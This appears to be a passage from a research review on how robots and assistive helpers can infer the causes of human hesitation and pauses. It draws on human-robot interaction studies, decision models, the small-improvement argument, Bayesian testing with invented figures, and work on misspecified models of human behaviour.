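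Wang and colleagues explain that people who step in late often grasp the arm close to the hole and usually let go very near it, so position already indicates which hole they mean. The way they combined the evidence may also have contributed to the loss. They raised the probability from timing to the power 0.8 and the probability from position to the power 0.2, because this worked best on corrections from the first 80% of the path. If the timing of a late correction is uninformative but its position favours the blue hole by 50 to 1, position alone makes the blue hole 98% likely, but these weights reduce that to 69%. A lower weight on timing might have avoided some of the loss, so the results don't rule out useful information in late timing.

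### What waiting before a correction can mean

Many participants stepped in only when the robot had almost finished. They may have approved of what it was doing until then. Wang and colleagues cite work by Spencer and colleagues in which the moment a person steps in marks the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. If this is right, waiting shows how much error a person will tolerate.

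But someone may also wait because they can't yet tell where the robot is going. If its paths to the red hole and the blue hole begin the same way, the person has nothing to correct until the paths separate. By waiting, they haven't approved of the red hole, because they don't know the robot is heading for it.

People also need time to react. In the experiment by Hardwick and colleagues, participants took 0.29 seconds on average to start reaching for a target after it appeared. A robot moving at 20 cm per second would travel about 6 cm in that time. If the robot counted all its movement before a person's correction as acceptable, it would count about 6 cm that the person was already trying to prevent, and probably more, since recognising a mistake takes longer than noticing a target.

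The network learned from real correction times, so its predictions include a typical reaction delay. However, its inputs describe only the robot's path and the goal, not the person. If someone reacts unusually slowly, the method cannot account for this and may attribute the delay to a different goal. The researchers also divided the data by trajectory, so the same person's corrections could appear in both training and testing.

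In an earlier analysis, the same group also found that people tended to step in sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot seemed more competent. An early correction therefore does not always indicate a serious mistake.

More than half of the episodes had no correction. A participant who did nothing may have been satisfied, may have missed the mistake, or may have decided too late to act. The goal estimates used only episodes with corrections, so they can't show which of these happened. The task also limits what the timing can show about values. The experimenters decided which hole was right, and participants expected to be paid for getting blocks into it. When a robot is handing someone a drink, that person may be less sure what they want, and may accept the wrong drink because stopping the robot is too much trouble.

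### Counting a still hand as hesitation

In a factory, a robot might slow down or offer help when a worker hesitates, but it first needs a way to detect hesitation. Xiong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Vision-Based Framework Integrating Attention and Action Cues*, propose a measure based on the speed of the worker's hand. At each moment t, they record hesitation when three conditions hold:

H(t) = 1 if C(t) = 1, G(t) = 1 and v(t) < v_th, and 0 otherwise

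C(t) is 1 while the person and the robot are working together, G(t) is 1 while the current operation is unfinished, v(t) is the speed of the hand, and v_th is a threshold. The hesitation score is then

time with H = 1 / total time working together

The full formula adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Xiong and colleagues treat this score as one of five signs of cognitive demand. The other four measure how long the worker attends to the assembly, the stored parts and the instructions, and how often the worker's attention moves between areas.

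Their definition combines pauses with very different causes, and their examples include both waiting for the robot and preparing the next action. If a worker's hand is still for 6 seconds of a 20-second operation with a robot, those 6 seconds could include either or both.

| Why the hand is still | Time | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The robot has not arrived with the part | 4 s | A faster robot |
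| The worker is reading the instructions | 1 s | A clearer display |
| The worker can't work out how the part fits | 1 s | A hint |

The score is 6/20, or 0.30. It would be the same if the worker had spent all 6 seconds working out how the part fits. A stiff hand that moves slowly throughout could also fall below the threshold, and so could a steady hand tightening a screw.

Confusing these causes could make the robot's response counterproductive. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a sustained rise in hesitation might call for a slower or smoother handover. But if the worker is waiting for the robot, a slower handover that adds 4 seconds to the wait raises the hesitation score from 0.30 to 10/24, or 0.42, which might lead the robot to slow down again.

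In a test of the system, ten people assembled a simplified gearbox at three levels of difficulty while a robot brought them parts. Their ratings of their workload increased with difficulty, from 6.75 to 7.26 to 8.45. The overall score, which combines all five signs, was significantly associated with measurements of heart activity in seven of the nine people with complete data, although the paper doesn't report the direction or size of these associations.

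The evidence for the hesitation measure alone is much weaker. In one example, two periods of hesitation coincided with changes in skin conductance and muscle activity, but similar changes occurred at other times. The paper shows how hesitation varied within tasks, but it doesn't test whether people hesitated more when the task was harder. Even if they did, a harder task with more deliveries could produce more waiting without more uncertainty.

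A person's posture can sometimes distinguish cases that hand speed does not. *Timely Negotiation and Correction of Shared Intentions With Body Motion* (2019) describes a robot that can hand an object to either of a person's hands. If the person holds out neither hand, the robot treats them as not having communicated a preference. If they hold out both, it infers that either hand is fine and that it should choose quickly. The person may stand still for equally long in both cases, but only holding out both hands indicates indifference. The designers chose these rules, and someone with neither hand out may not have noticed the robot.

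### Pauses in the data used to train robots

Many robots learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, which may include the demonstrator's pauses. If a demonstrator stopped to let someone reach past, the robot should learn to do the same, but if they stopped because they couldn't read a label, a robot that can read it doesn't need to stop. The recorded movement may look the same in both cases, so a robot that only copies movement could learn an unnecessary pause.

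*HABIT* (2026), a data set for training robots to work around people, includes a measure of the first kind of behaviour. It counts how often a trained robot visibly retreats, instead of colliding, when a person's arm enters its workspace. Of the two control models compared, π0.5 retreated every time. It was also faster than the other model, GR00T N1.6, both to respond to gestures and to continue after the person had finished their part.

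These delays were hard to measure because the robots constantly made small movements, so there was no clear moment when they started to respond. The researchers therefore stopped timing when the gripper reached its next target. Their figures include both the robot's reaction time and its movement time, much as a person's response time includes non-decision time. A robot with a slow arm would appear less responsive to people even if it had recognised the gesture at once.

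### Giving way when two hands reach for the same thing

When two people reach for the same object, one of them may stop or pull back to let the other take it. In *Did you see it hesitate?*, Moon, Parker and colleagues (2011) studied the trajectories of such gestures alongside ordinary arm movements to find out what the gestures could communicate between people and robots.

Moon (2012) developed this work into a design for robot movements in *What should a robot do?*. A pilot experiment and six online surveys showed that people perceive hesitation in a robot arm that mimics human hesitation. Moon extracted a characteristic pattern of acceleration, the Acceleration-based Hesitation Profile, from the recorded human movements. A robot can use this profile to avoid a collision while showing that it is hesitating. People recognised the hesitation both when they watched the robot and when they worked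 with it.

People recognised the robot's hesitation gestures, but the gestures did not significantly change their opinion of the robot or the team's performance compared with the abrupt stops typical of industrial robots. *Design of Hesitation Gestures for Nonverbal Human-Robot Negotiation of Conflicts* describes a later system, the Negotiative Hesitation Generator, which also uses features of human hesitation but lets the robot respond to the person during a conflict. Moon's *Negotiating with robots* found, in experiments with frequent conflicts over shared resources, that such exchanges could resolve conflicts faster and significantly improve the outcome of the task without making it less safe.

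An observer can tell from a gesture like a polite pause over the coffee that a person is yielding, but not how much they are giving up.

### What viewers thought a robot's pause meant

Experimenters can control a robot precisely enough to change the timing of a reach without changing its path. Zhou, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2018), in *Expressive Robot Motion Timing*, did this with a robot arm that carried a cup from a table to where a person could take it. They made 20 versions of the movement by combining two overall speeds with five patterns of speeding up and slowing down, each with and without a pause.

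To avoid suggesting an interpretation, the researchers first asked 61 people open questions. Each person watched eight randomly chosen versions, described the robot in adjectives and guessed what was in the cup. People often called the robot natural or smooth, or unnatural or jerky. Many also used words such as "careful", "cautious", "deliberate", "hesitant" and "indecisive". The researchers divided these last words into two groups, those for a robot that seemed able but careful and those for one that seemed unsure and less able, but they acknowledge that the exact division is difficult. Viewers could not always tell caution from lack of ability.

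A second experiment asked 40 people to rate four versions on seven-point scales.

| Impression | Effect of a pause | Effect of moving faster |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Less competent | Not significant |
| Confidence | Less confident | More confident |
| Disposition | More negative | Not significant |
| Naturalness | Less natural | Not significant |
| Weight of the cup | Not significant | Lighter |

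Viewers' comments suggested that a pause made the robot seem to be planning, uncertain about something or trying to locate something. These interpretations correspond to planning difficulty and perceptual uncertainty. Unlike the people filmed with two bowls, this robot had only one cup to carry, so viewers had little reason to think about preference.

Zhou and colleagues then tried to explain the ratings with a model of how viewers reason. In the model, viewers assume that a robot gathers information as it moves and chooses its timing to balance speed against how certain it will be at the end, so a robot that starts out unsure should take longer. The model explained why slow movement looked less confident, but not why a pause did, because the robot moved faster before and after the pause and took the same total time as it did without one.

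The researchers therefore added the assumption that the robot sees less clearly when it moves fast:

information gained = sum of (time × quality at rest / (1 + r × speed))

An r of 100 fitted the ratings best. Suppose the arm turns through 1 radian (about 57 degrees) in 4 seconds. At a steady 0.25 radians per second, it gains 4/26, or 0.15 units of information. If it stops for 2 seconds and moves at 0.5 radians per second for the other 2, it gains 2 + 2/51, or about 2.04. The pause makes the movement 13 times more informative without taking more time, so it suits a robot that is unsure about something.

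The model's predictions correlated at 0.86 with average ratings of confidence. This is encouraging but not strong evidence that viewers reason this way, because the researchers adjusted three quantities to fit only eight averages, and the same procedure achieved an average correlation of 0.3 with random data. The best-fitting value of r was the highest they tried, so a higher one might have fitted better.

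### Whether shape adds anything to duration

Zhou and colleagues showed that viewers respond to how a robot distributes its movement over time as well as to how long the movement takes. In a later study, Bector and colleagues also varied what the robot did around its pauses. They showed 55 people four animations of a robot arm approaching an object and asked which state each animation expressed. Viewers could choose from the four intended states, answer "none" or name another state.

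| Intended state | Pauses | Length of each pause | Retreats | Viewers who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 1 | 1.67 s | 0 | 47 of 55 |
| Curious | 2 | 1.25 s | 0 | 29 of 55 |
| Hesitant | 5 | 1.67 s | 3 | 34 of 55 |
| Fearful | 4 | 1.25 s | 1 | 38 of 55 |

The curious robot also turned to look at the object from the side, and the fearful one shivered and pulled back abruptly. Each pause was exactly the same length for the confident and hesitant robots, so an observer who measured only one pause could not have told them apart. But the hesitant robot stopped five times, for a total of more than 8 seconds. Viewers could have noticed the extra time as well as the retreats, so this comparison isolates the effect of shape less well than the earlier experiment did.

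Viewers saw all four animations together, with the four intended answers among the options, so they could have worked out some answers by elimination. Before seeing the options, they had described each robot in their own words. The most common word for the hesitant robot was "confused", which could equally describe a robot that can't identify the object or one that hasn't decided what to do.

In the second part of the study, Bector and colleagues changed one feature at a time. Lengthening each pause from 0.625 to 2.5 seconds made the hesitant robot look more hesitant to 36 viewers and less hesitant to 5. It also made the fearful robot look more fearful and the confident one less confident, but viewers of the curious robot were almost evenly split, with 24 choosing one version and 22 the other. The effect of a longer pause therefore depended on the rest of the movement. Raising the number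 of retreats from one to five had a much clearer effect, with 54 viewers finding the robot more hesitant and only 1 finding it less hesitant.

Observers can therefore infer things from shape that they can't infer from the duration of one pause, though it is less clear that their inferences are correct. The researchers programmed the movements in both studies, so the viewers never saw a robot that was really unsure. To use shape to explain a human pause, a helper would need to know how people move when they can't read a label, when their goal is unsettled and when they like both options equally.

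### Acted hesitation

Bangalore Raghu and colleagues have published recordings of dancers acting out hesitation on request. The 14 dancers expressed slight, significant or extreme hesitancy while reaching towards a tower of wooden blocks. Eleven of them also guided a robot arm through the same reach by hand. The data set contains 84 recordings of the dancers' own reaches, 66 of the robot arm and 70 of whole-body movements that express extreme hesitancy.

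The researchers kept the starting point and target the same for every reach, so differences between recordings should come from how the dancers expressed hesitancy. They chose dancers because trained performers can repeat a movement reliably and make the three levels clearly different. This is useful for designing a robot whose hesitation people can recognise, but it is a disadvantage for studying real hesitation, which may be irregular, hard to see or deliberately hidden.

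The dancers knew they would reach for the tower and where it was, and their instructions gave them no reason to be unsure. The hesitancy labels describe how hesitant a movement should look, not why the person hesitated. A program trained on these recordings might learn to recognise extreme hesitancy very accurately, but it could not learn to distinguish hesitation caused by an unreadable label from hesitation caused by an unsettled goal, because neither cause was present. The dancers could also watch one another's demonstrations with the robot for about ten minutes beforehand, so some similarities between their movements may come from copying.

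Bangalore Raghu and colleagues suggest comparing dancers with actors and puppeteers to find out which signs of hesitancy they all share and which come from a particular training. But performers may share a sign either because people really move that way when they are unsure or because audiences have learned to expect it. The human movements from which Moon derived the acceleration profile are better evidence of how people really move, because they came from studies of conflicts over shared objects, but they cover only one cause of hesitation.

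## Further observations and interventions that separate the causes

Besides timing a pause, a helper can change something in the kitchen while the person's hand is still in the air and see whether the person then moves. If the person takes a cup as soon as the helper turns up the light, it becomes more likely that they paused because they couldn't read a label. Like the laboratory experiments, these tests rely on selective influence.

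### What each test should do

The predictions in this table follow from the definitions of the causes. They are not experimental findings.

| Test | Pauses that should shorten | Selective-influence assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Make the scene clearer | Perceptual uncertainty | Better light changes what the person can see, but not what they want or how careful they are |
| Clear the path | Planning difficulty, and execution time if the glass made the reach slower | Moving the glass doesn't hint at which cup to take |
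| Let the person rehearse the movement | Planning difficulty, and perhaps some stiffness | Rehearsal doesn't give the person extra time to read the labels or think about the evening |
| Improve one option slightly | Weak preference | The bonus adds a little value and leaves the person's goals alone |
| State the goal | Goal ambiguity | The statement settles the goal without changing how much the person likes either drink |
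| Repeat the choice | Perceptual uncertainty and planning difficulty, as the person learns the layout | Goals, tastes and caution stay the same from one evening to the next |
| Watch the gaze | None, but looking at the glass suggests planning and peering at a label suggests a poor view | The person looks where they would have looked if nobody were watching |
| Ask | Goal ambiguity, if the question helps the person decide | The person knows why they stopped, and the question doesn't create the answer |

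Any of these assumptions can fail. If the glass stands in front of the coffee, a helper who moves it may seem to be recommending coffee, so clearing the space around both cups would be better. A helper who says "you have an early start tomorrow" may end the pause by changing the person's mind, and then can't tell what the person would have chosen alone. A pause can also end by itself while the helper is finding the light switch, so the helper needs to know roughly how long similar pauses last when nobody intervenes.

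Gaze can be ambiguous. Someone who likes both drinks equally might look back and forth between the cups, but so might someone trying to read two small labels. When the choice is repeated, the helper can learn more by swapping the cups' positions. If the person pauses only when the coffee is behind the glass, the glass is probably causing the pause.

Asking is the quickest test when the person knows the answer. Someone who can't read the labels or has a stiff hand will usually say so. But the answer to a general question can leave out details the helper needs. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who tells a robot they want oatmeal for breakfast. The robot still doesn't know whether to use milk or water, which toppings to prepare or what order to work in, and finding out would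 take many more questions. In the kitchen, a person with a weak preference and a person with an unsettled goal might both answer "I don't know which one I want", so the helper needs another test to tell them apart.

### A small bonus

Philosophers of value use the small-improvement argument to test whether two options that a person can't rank are equally good. *Hard cases of comparison* (Messerli and Reuter, 2016) adapts an example from Joseph Raz, in which someone judges a career as a lawyer to be neither better nor worse than a career as an artist. Two extra days of holiday would make the law career slightly better than it was. If the two careers had been equal, the person should now prefer law. If the person still can't rank them, it seems the careers weren't equal.

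Raz concludes that such options are incomparable. Ruth Chang thinks they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. On both views, a slight bonus settles a choice between equals but not a harder conflict, and this matters more for the helper than the disagreement does. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, calls the attitude in the harder conflict insensitive to mild sweetening. The person has no preference between A and B, and prefers each with a sweetener to the same option without one. Yet they have no preference between sweetened A and plain B, or between plain A and sweetened B.

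The invented values from the kitchen scene show how this could work. An indifferent person values both drinks at 6. Adding a biscuit worth 0.5 to the coffee raises its value to 6.5, so they take the coffee. For a person torn between work and sleep, the biscuit raises the coffee from 10 to 10.5 for work and from 2 to 2.5 for sleep, while camomile stays at 2 for work and 10 for sleep. Coffee is still much better for work and much worse for sleep, so the biscuit doesn't help the person choose between the two goals.

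This reasoning fails if the person has already decided to weight the goals equally. They would then average the values, get 6.5 against 6, and take the coffee, as the indifferent person would. The drift-diffusion model averages in the same way. In the earlier example, a bonus of 0.5 would shorten the mean response time from 1.93 to about 1.66 seconds for both the person with a weak preference and the person who switches rapidly between goals. So the test can identify an unsettled goal only if the person handles the conflict without averaging. A change of about a quarter of a second would also be hard to notice in a single reach.

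The helper may also add the bonus to the less preferred drink. If the person prefers coffee by 0.2 and the helper adds something worth 0.2 to the camomile, the drinks become equal and the pause should get slightly longer. Hare's definition covers a sweetener on either side, and a helper who gets no result from a biscuit beside one cup should try it beside the other.

### How people respond to the bonus

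Messerli and Reuter tested the argument on members of the public recruited online. One group imagined choosing between careers at two similar law firms, and another between careers as a lawyer and as an artist. Those who judged neither option better then saw the same choice with two days of holiday added to one option. For the two law firms, 84.7% now preferred the firm with the extra holiday. For the lawyer and the artist, 78.6% remained undecided. A second study, with smaller decisions and a bonus of one dollar, gave a similar but weaker result. Most people (77.4%) preferred the fitness club with the bonus when choosing between two clubs, while 60% stayed undecided between doing sport and going out with friends.

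Some people may have stayed undecided because the bonus was worth nothing to them. Messerli and Reuter checked this by asking whether the law career with extra holiday was better than the law career without it. Of the 33 people who were undecided both times between lawyer and artist, only 20 said the extra holiday made the law career better. Some of the other 13 may have been repeating their earlier answer without much thought. Those 20 are fewer than half of the 42 who were undecided at the start, so the full pattern that philosophers describe was common but not typical.

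In a third study, 71 people who couldn't rank a career as a lawyer against one as an architect said how many extra days of holiday would settle the choice, and the average was about nine. A large enough bonus can therefore resolve a hard choice too, so a helper who offers a whole cake instead of a biscuit will learn very little. People who cared more about holidays did not ask for noticeably fewer days. Messerli and Reuter take this as evidence that people were making a rough comparison of the careers all along, because if only the holidays had mattered, those who valued them most should have needed the fewest.

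These studies support the small-improvement test as a way to distinguish two kinds of indecision, with some reservations. They used questionnaires and report participants' judgments, not their response times. The options in the easy cases were also nearly identical. Coffee and camomile are different kinds of drink even for someone who likes them equally, so a biscuit might not settle that choice as readily as two days of holiday settle a choice between law firms.

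The argument's logic is also disputed, because it assumes that preferences are transitive. If coffee with a biscuit is better than coffee, and coffee is exactly as good as camomile, then coffee with a biscuit must be better than camomile. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, shows that one can instead assume that any two options can be ranked or are equal, and conclude that transitivity fails. Inferring a conflict between goals from a bonus that fails to settle the choice therefore requires a separate reason to trust transitivity. *Small amendment arguments* works out exactly which conditions of rationality the inference needs, and real people may not meet them. For example, someone who ignores differences as small as a biscuit will not respond to the biscuit, even if their goals do not conflict.

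### Not knowing one's own preference

A person who stays undecided after the bonus may have a definite preference they haven't yet discovered, rather than a real conflict. Donald Regan, for example, holds that any two options can be ranked by a common value, so either one is better or they are exactly equal.

Messerli and Reuter consider two versions of the objection. In the first, people may be unsure of the facts, since it is harder to predict life as an artist than to compare two law firms. The study with everyday choices is a reasonable answer, because most people know what an evening with friends is like, and many still could not decide. In the second, people are unsure how much they themselves value each option. Messerli and Reuter reply that if the options were merely too close in value to tell apart, the bonus should have decided the choice for most people.

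That reply works only if the person's uncertainty is smaller than the bonus. Suppose someone's best guess is that they like the drinks equally, but they think the true difference could easily be 2 either way (a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2). Adding a biscuit worth 0.5 to the coffee raises the probability that coffee is the better choice from 50% to only 60%. They would still have good reason to keep thinking, so they would pause despite the bonus, just as they would if their goals conflicted. Messerli and Reuter say their data seem to refute Regan, but the answers show only that people can't rank the options, and they might be unable to do that even if a ranking existed.

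The helper could try to separate these cases by offering a sip of each drink. Tasting tells the person more about which drink they like, but not whether to work or sleep. The person may also not know how much finishing the work tonight matters to them, and tasting won't tell them that either. It may then be impossible to tell from outside whether they haven't settled on a goal or don't know the goal they have. In both cases, the helper should avoid recording indifference.

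Ignorance about the cups causes a different problem. Suppose the person is torn between work and sleep but also can't read the labels, and the helper puts a biscuit by the left cup. Each cup is equally likely to hold coffee or camomile, so the biscuit makes the left one look like the better bet. Yet if the person could read the labels, they would have no preference for the left cup, whichever drink it held. Philosophers disagree about whether such a person is rationally required to take the left cup. If the person does take it, the helper may wrongly conclude that their preference was weak, so it makes sense to turn up the light before offering the biscuit.

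### Three tests on the two cups

Bayes' rule shows how to combine the evidence from several tests. All the input probabilities in this example are invented. Before the reach, the helper assigns a probability of 0.25 to each of four causes: an unsettled goal, a poor view, a difficult movement (in planning or execution) and a weak preference. The probability of a two-second pause is 0.20 if the cause is a difficult movement and 0.30 if it is any of the others.

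The helper multiplies each prior by the probability of the pause given that cause, which gives 0.075 for three of the causes and 0.05 for movement. Dividing each by their total, 0.275, gives 0.27, 0.27, 0.18 and 0.27, so the helper has learned almost nothing about the cause from the pause alone.

The helper turns up the light, and the pause continues. If the person couldn't read the labels, the pause had only a 0.2 chance of continuing. For the other causes the chance was 0.9 rather than 1, because a pause can always end for unrelated reasons. The helper then clears the path, and finally puts a biscuit by one of the cups, but the person still doesn't move.

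| | Unsettled goal | Poor view | Difficult movement | Weak preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the pause | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Chance of surviving better light | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| After better light | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Chance of surviving a cleared path | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| After a cleared path | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Chance of surviving a small bonus | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
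| After a small bonus | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

An unsettled goal is now four times as likely as a weak preference. All of that difference comes from the bonus, since the first two tests favour neither cause over the other. The probability of a poor view rises from 0.09 to 0.14 at the last step, although the biscuit gives no new information about the person's eyesight. It rises because weak preference has lost most of its probability, which the remaining causes now share.

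If the person had taken a cup when the biscuit appeared, the same figures would give a probability of 0.76 for weak preference and 0.19 for an unsettled goal.

Both conclusions depend on the bonus leaving the person's goal unchanged. Suppose that instead of adding a biscuit, the helper offers to carry the coffee to the desk. This is a small favour, but it also reminds the person of the work waiting there, and may settle what the evening is for. If the person's goal was unsettled, the pause might then have only a 0.2 chance of continuing, the same as for a weak preference. If the person still doesn't move, the probabilities become 0.28, 0.25, 0.19 and 0.28, so the test no longer separates an unsettled goal from a weak preference. If the person does take a cup, each of these two causes has a probability of 0.48. A helper who mistook the favour for a pure bonus would have put weak preference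 at 0.76 and recorded the person as indifferent, perhaps wrongly.

The calculation also treats the tests as independent. Multiplying the figures will exaggerate the evidence if dim light and a crowded table usually go together, or if the person finds three interventions in a row annoying and stops to see what the helper will do next.

### Choosing an informative test

A helper with time for only one test should pick the one likely to reduce their uncertainty most. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, give robots a rule for doing this. The robot has a belief b, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the person, and measures its uncertainty by the entropy

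H(b) = −Σ b(state) × log b(state)

For each possible action, the robot predicts how a person in each state would respond, works out what it would then believe, and calculates how far the entropy should fall on average. It prefers actions with a large expected fall.

After the pause, the helper's uncertainty is 1.98 bits, close to the maximum of 2 for four causes. Using the invented figures above, turning up the light should reduce it by 0.33 bits on average, clearing the path by 0.26 and adding the bonus by 0.25. The expected reduction from waiting is zero if the pause is equally likely to continue whatever its cause.

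Sadigh and colleagues applied the rule to a self-driving car trying to determine whether a nearby human driver is attentive. They assumed that drivers choose actions that suit their own aims and that a distracted driver gives less weight to avoiding collisions. From this, the car derived on its own that it should edge into the other driver's lane, brake slightly in front of them, or creep forward at a junction. An attentive driver would react, while a distracted one might carry on. *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018) makes the same point about a robot car trying to change lanes. If it waits, an aggressive driver and a cautious one both keep their speed, so the car can't tell them apart.

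Eight people then drove in a simulator, and the researchers told them when to pay attention and when to play a game on a phone, so the correct answer was known. The car that probed identified the driver's state more accurately than one that only watched, for both attentive and distracted drivers. The car also had to account for safety, so it moved back into its own lane or made room when the driver seemed distracted. The study is small, and the car had only two explanations to choose between, so it would probably have classified a driver who braked slowly because of a stiff leg as distracted.

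Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that a probe may change the state it is meant to measure, for instance by making a defensive driver more aggressive. A driver looking at a phone might also look up when a car edges into their lane. The offer to carry the coffee to the desk has the same problem. The researchers did not test whether people accept being probed this way. *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (2025) extends the approach to estimating the states of several people at once.

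### Leading a person to a revealing choice

Ghose and colleagues look for situations in which people with different goals would do different things next. They call these critical decision points. For each situation, they compare the actions that each goal would lead to and add up the differences:

M = sum over all pairs of goals of D(next action under one goal, next action under the other)

where D measures how different two sets of action probabilities are. Suppose the helper carries both cups into a hallway between the study and the bedroom. Someone who wants to work turns towards the study 90% of the time, and someone who wants to sleep does so 10% of the time. Using the difference in those probabilities as D gives an M of 0.8. Back at the table, where both might start by picking up a spoon, M would be close to zero.

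The researchers tried this in a kitchen where a person and a robot took turns preparing one of 30 meals, and only the person knew which. When the meal could be a salad or a stew, the robot fetched ingredients that both needed. The person then put the kale in either the bowl or the pan, which revealed the meal. The robot's rule rewarded both actions useful for many meals and actions that would lead to a revealing choice.

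In simulations, a meal took 18.7 steps on average if nobody made a mistake. The new method added 0.7 steps. Sadigh and colleagues' method, which the researchers adapted to cooking, added 7.0 because it often took specific actions that turned out to be useless for the meal. A method that updated its beliefs without looking for revealing choices added 11.0. The new method also made its last wrong guess about the meal at around the halfway point, earlier than the others.

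The simulated cooks followed the same kind of recipes used to train the robot's predictions, so its training had prepared it for their behavior. The researchers report only two meals made with a real robot arm, and a researcher played the human partner. They also tested the idea in hide-and-seek, where the robot tried to drive the hider to a spot that would reveal the hider's planned route. In trials with a real robot, this method caught the hider in 27 steps, 24 fewer than simply chasing. A researcher controlled the hider in these trials too.

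Neither the person nor the robot could wait, which is the most important restriction for someone studying pauses. Ghose and colleagues also assume that the person acts rationally, makes no mistakes and keeps the same goal throughout. A person with an unsettled goal might stop again in the hallway, and a robot built on these assumptions could not represent that. Leading people to a revealing choice is a good way to discover a goal they already have, but it could push an undecided person into choosing one.

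### The cost of a wrong model

Every test depends on a model of how people respond, and that model will never be exactly right. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how much this matters when an observer infers what people want from what they do. The paper measures the model's error as its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the person's real behaviour, which is zero when the model gives every action its true probability and grows as the predictions get worse.

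They first show that when actions can vary continuously, as the position of a hand can, an arbitrarily small error in the model can lead to a squared error in the inferred reward of more than half the largest possible. Their proof constructs a person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions in the data, though they consider such a person unlikely in practice.

Their second result gives a limit on the damage:

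average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

Here c describes how sharply the probability of the observed actions falls as the assumed reward moves away from the best-fitting one. The result requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the value of chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must never make them more likely to choose vanilla. When the condition holds, halving the error in the model halves the limit on the squared error in the reward. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

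They tested this with a computer game in which players land a spacecraft on a pad. The ten players tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways, because they didn't allow properly for gravity. An observer who assumed skilled play could mistake where they were trying to land. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then gave the observer models that matched the program more and more closely. The observer's estimate of the pad's position improved steadily, and no small error in the model led to a disastrous error in the estimate.

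This is good news for anyone improving a model of human behaviour, but it gives little protection against mistaking a poor view for a weak preference. Hong and colleagues assume that the data would identify the true reward if the observer had the right model of the person. That assumption fails if the observer leaves sensitivity unknown, because the data can't separate sensitivity from strength of preference. An observer who instead fixes sensitivity at the wrong value makes a large error in the model. In the earlier example, a person who can't see well takes their preferred drink 62% of the time, while a model that assumes normal sight predicts 99.3%. The KL divergence is about 1.2, compared with 0.001 for a model that predicted 60%, so the limit on the error in the reward is much looser.

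*Human irrationality* (2021) compares how much harm people's irrationality does to reward inference with how much harm comes from misunderstanding it. An observer who knew what kind of irrational behaviour to expect could often infer rewards well. Wrongly assuming that people were rational apart from random noise harmed inference much more than the differences between kinds of irrationality did. In one example, a short-sighted agent goes to a nearby reward because it doesn't consider a larger, more distant one. An observer who assumes it considered both concludes that the nearer reward is worth almost as much. A helper would make a similar mistake if it assumed the person had considered both drinks, when they took the camomile because they hadn't noticed the coffee behind the glass.

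Leaving out a cause can be as harmful as modelling it badly. In the worked example, an unsettled goal reached a probability of 0.61 although none of the three interventions tested for it directly. Their results would have fitted distraction equally well. If the helper had included distraction as a fifth cause, with the same prior and the same chances as an unsettled goal, each would have ended at 0.38. Stating the goal, or asking about the evening, would test for an unsettled goal more directly than eliminating the alternatives.

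One way to keep explanations open is to track many of them at once. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that does this for goals and plans. The program models people as planning a limited number of steps, acting, and then planning again, so it can recognise a goal even when the plan fails. It keeps a set of guesses, each combining a goal with a partial plan, and gives more weight to those that predicted the latest action. It also restores goals it had dropped if later events make them plausible. Similarly, a helper who turned up the light and ruled out a poor view as the cause of a pause could reconsider on seeing the person squint. The program would need changes to explain a pause, because it treats planning as taking no time.

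Unlikely causes are worth keeping open because some mistakes are much more harmful than others. If the helper stops testing and hands over one of the cups at random, the average loss, using the invented values from earlier, is 4 if the goal is unsettled, 1 if the person clearly prefers one drink but can't read the label or reach it easily, and 0.1 if the preference is weak. At the final probabilities in the worked example, the expected loss is about 2.7. Even if the probabilities of an unsettled goal and a weak preference were swapped, making weak preference the more likely at 0.61, the expected loss would be 0.9, and two-thirds of it would come from the 15% chance that the person had not decided what they wanted from the evening.
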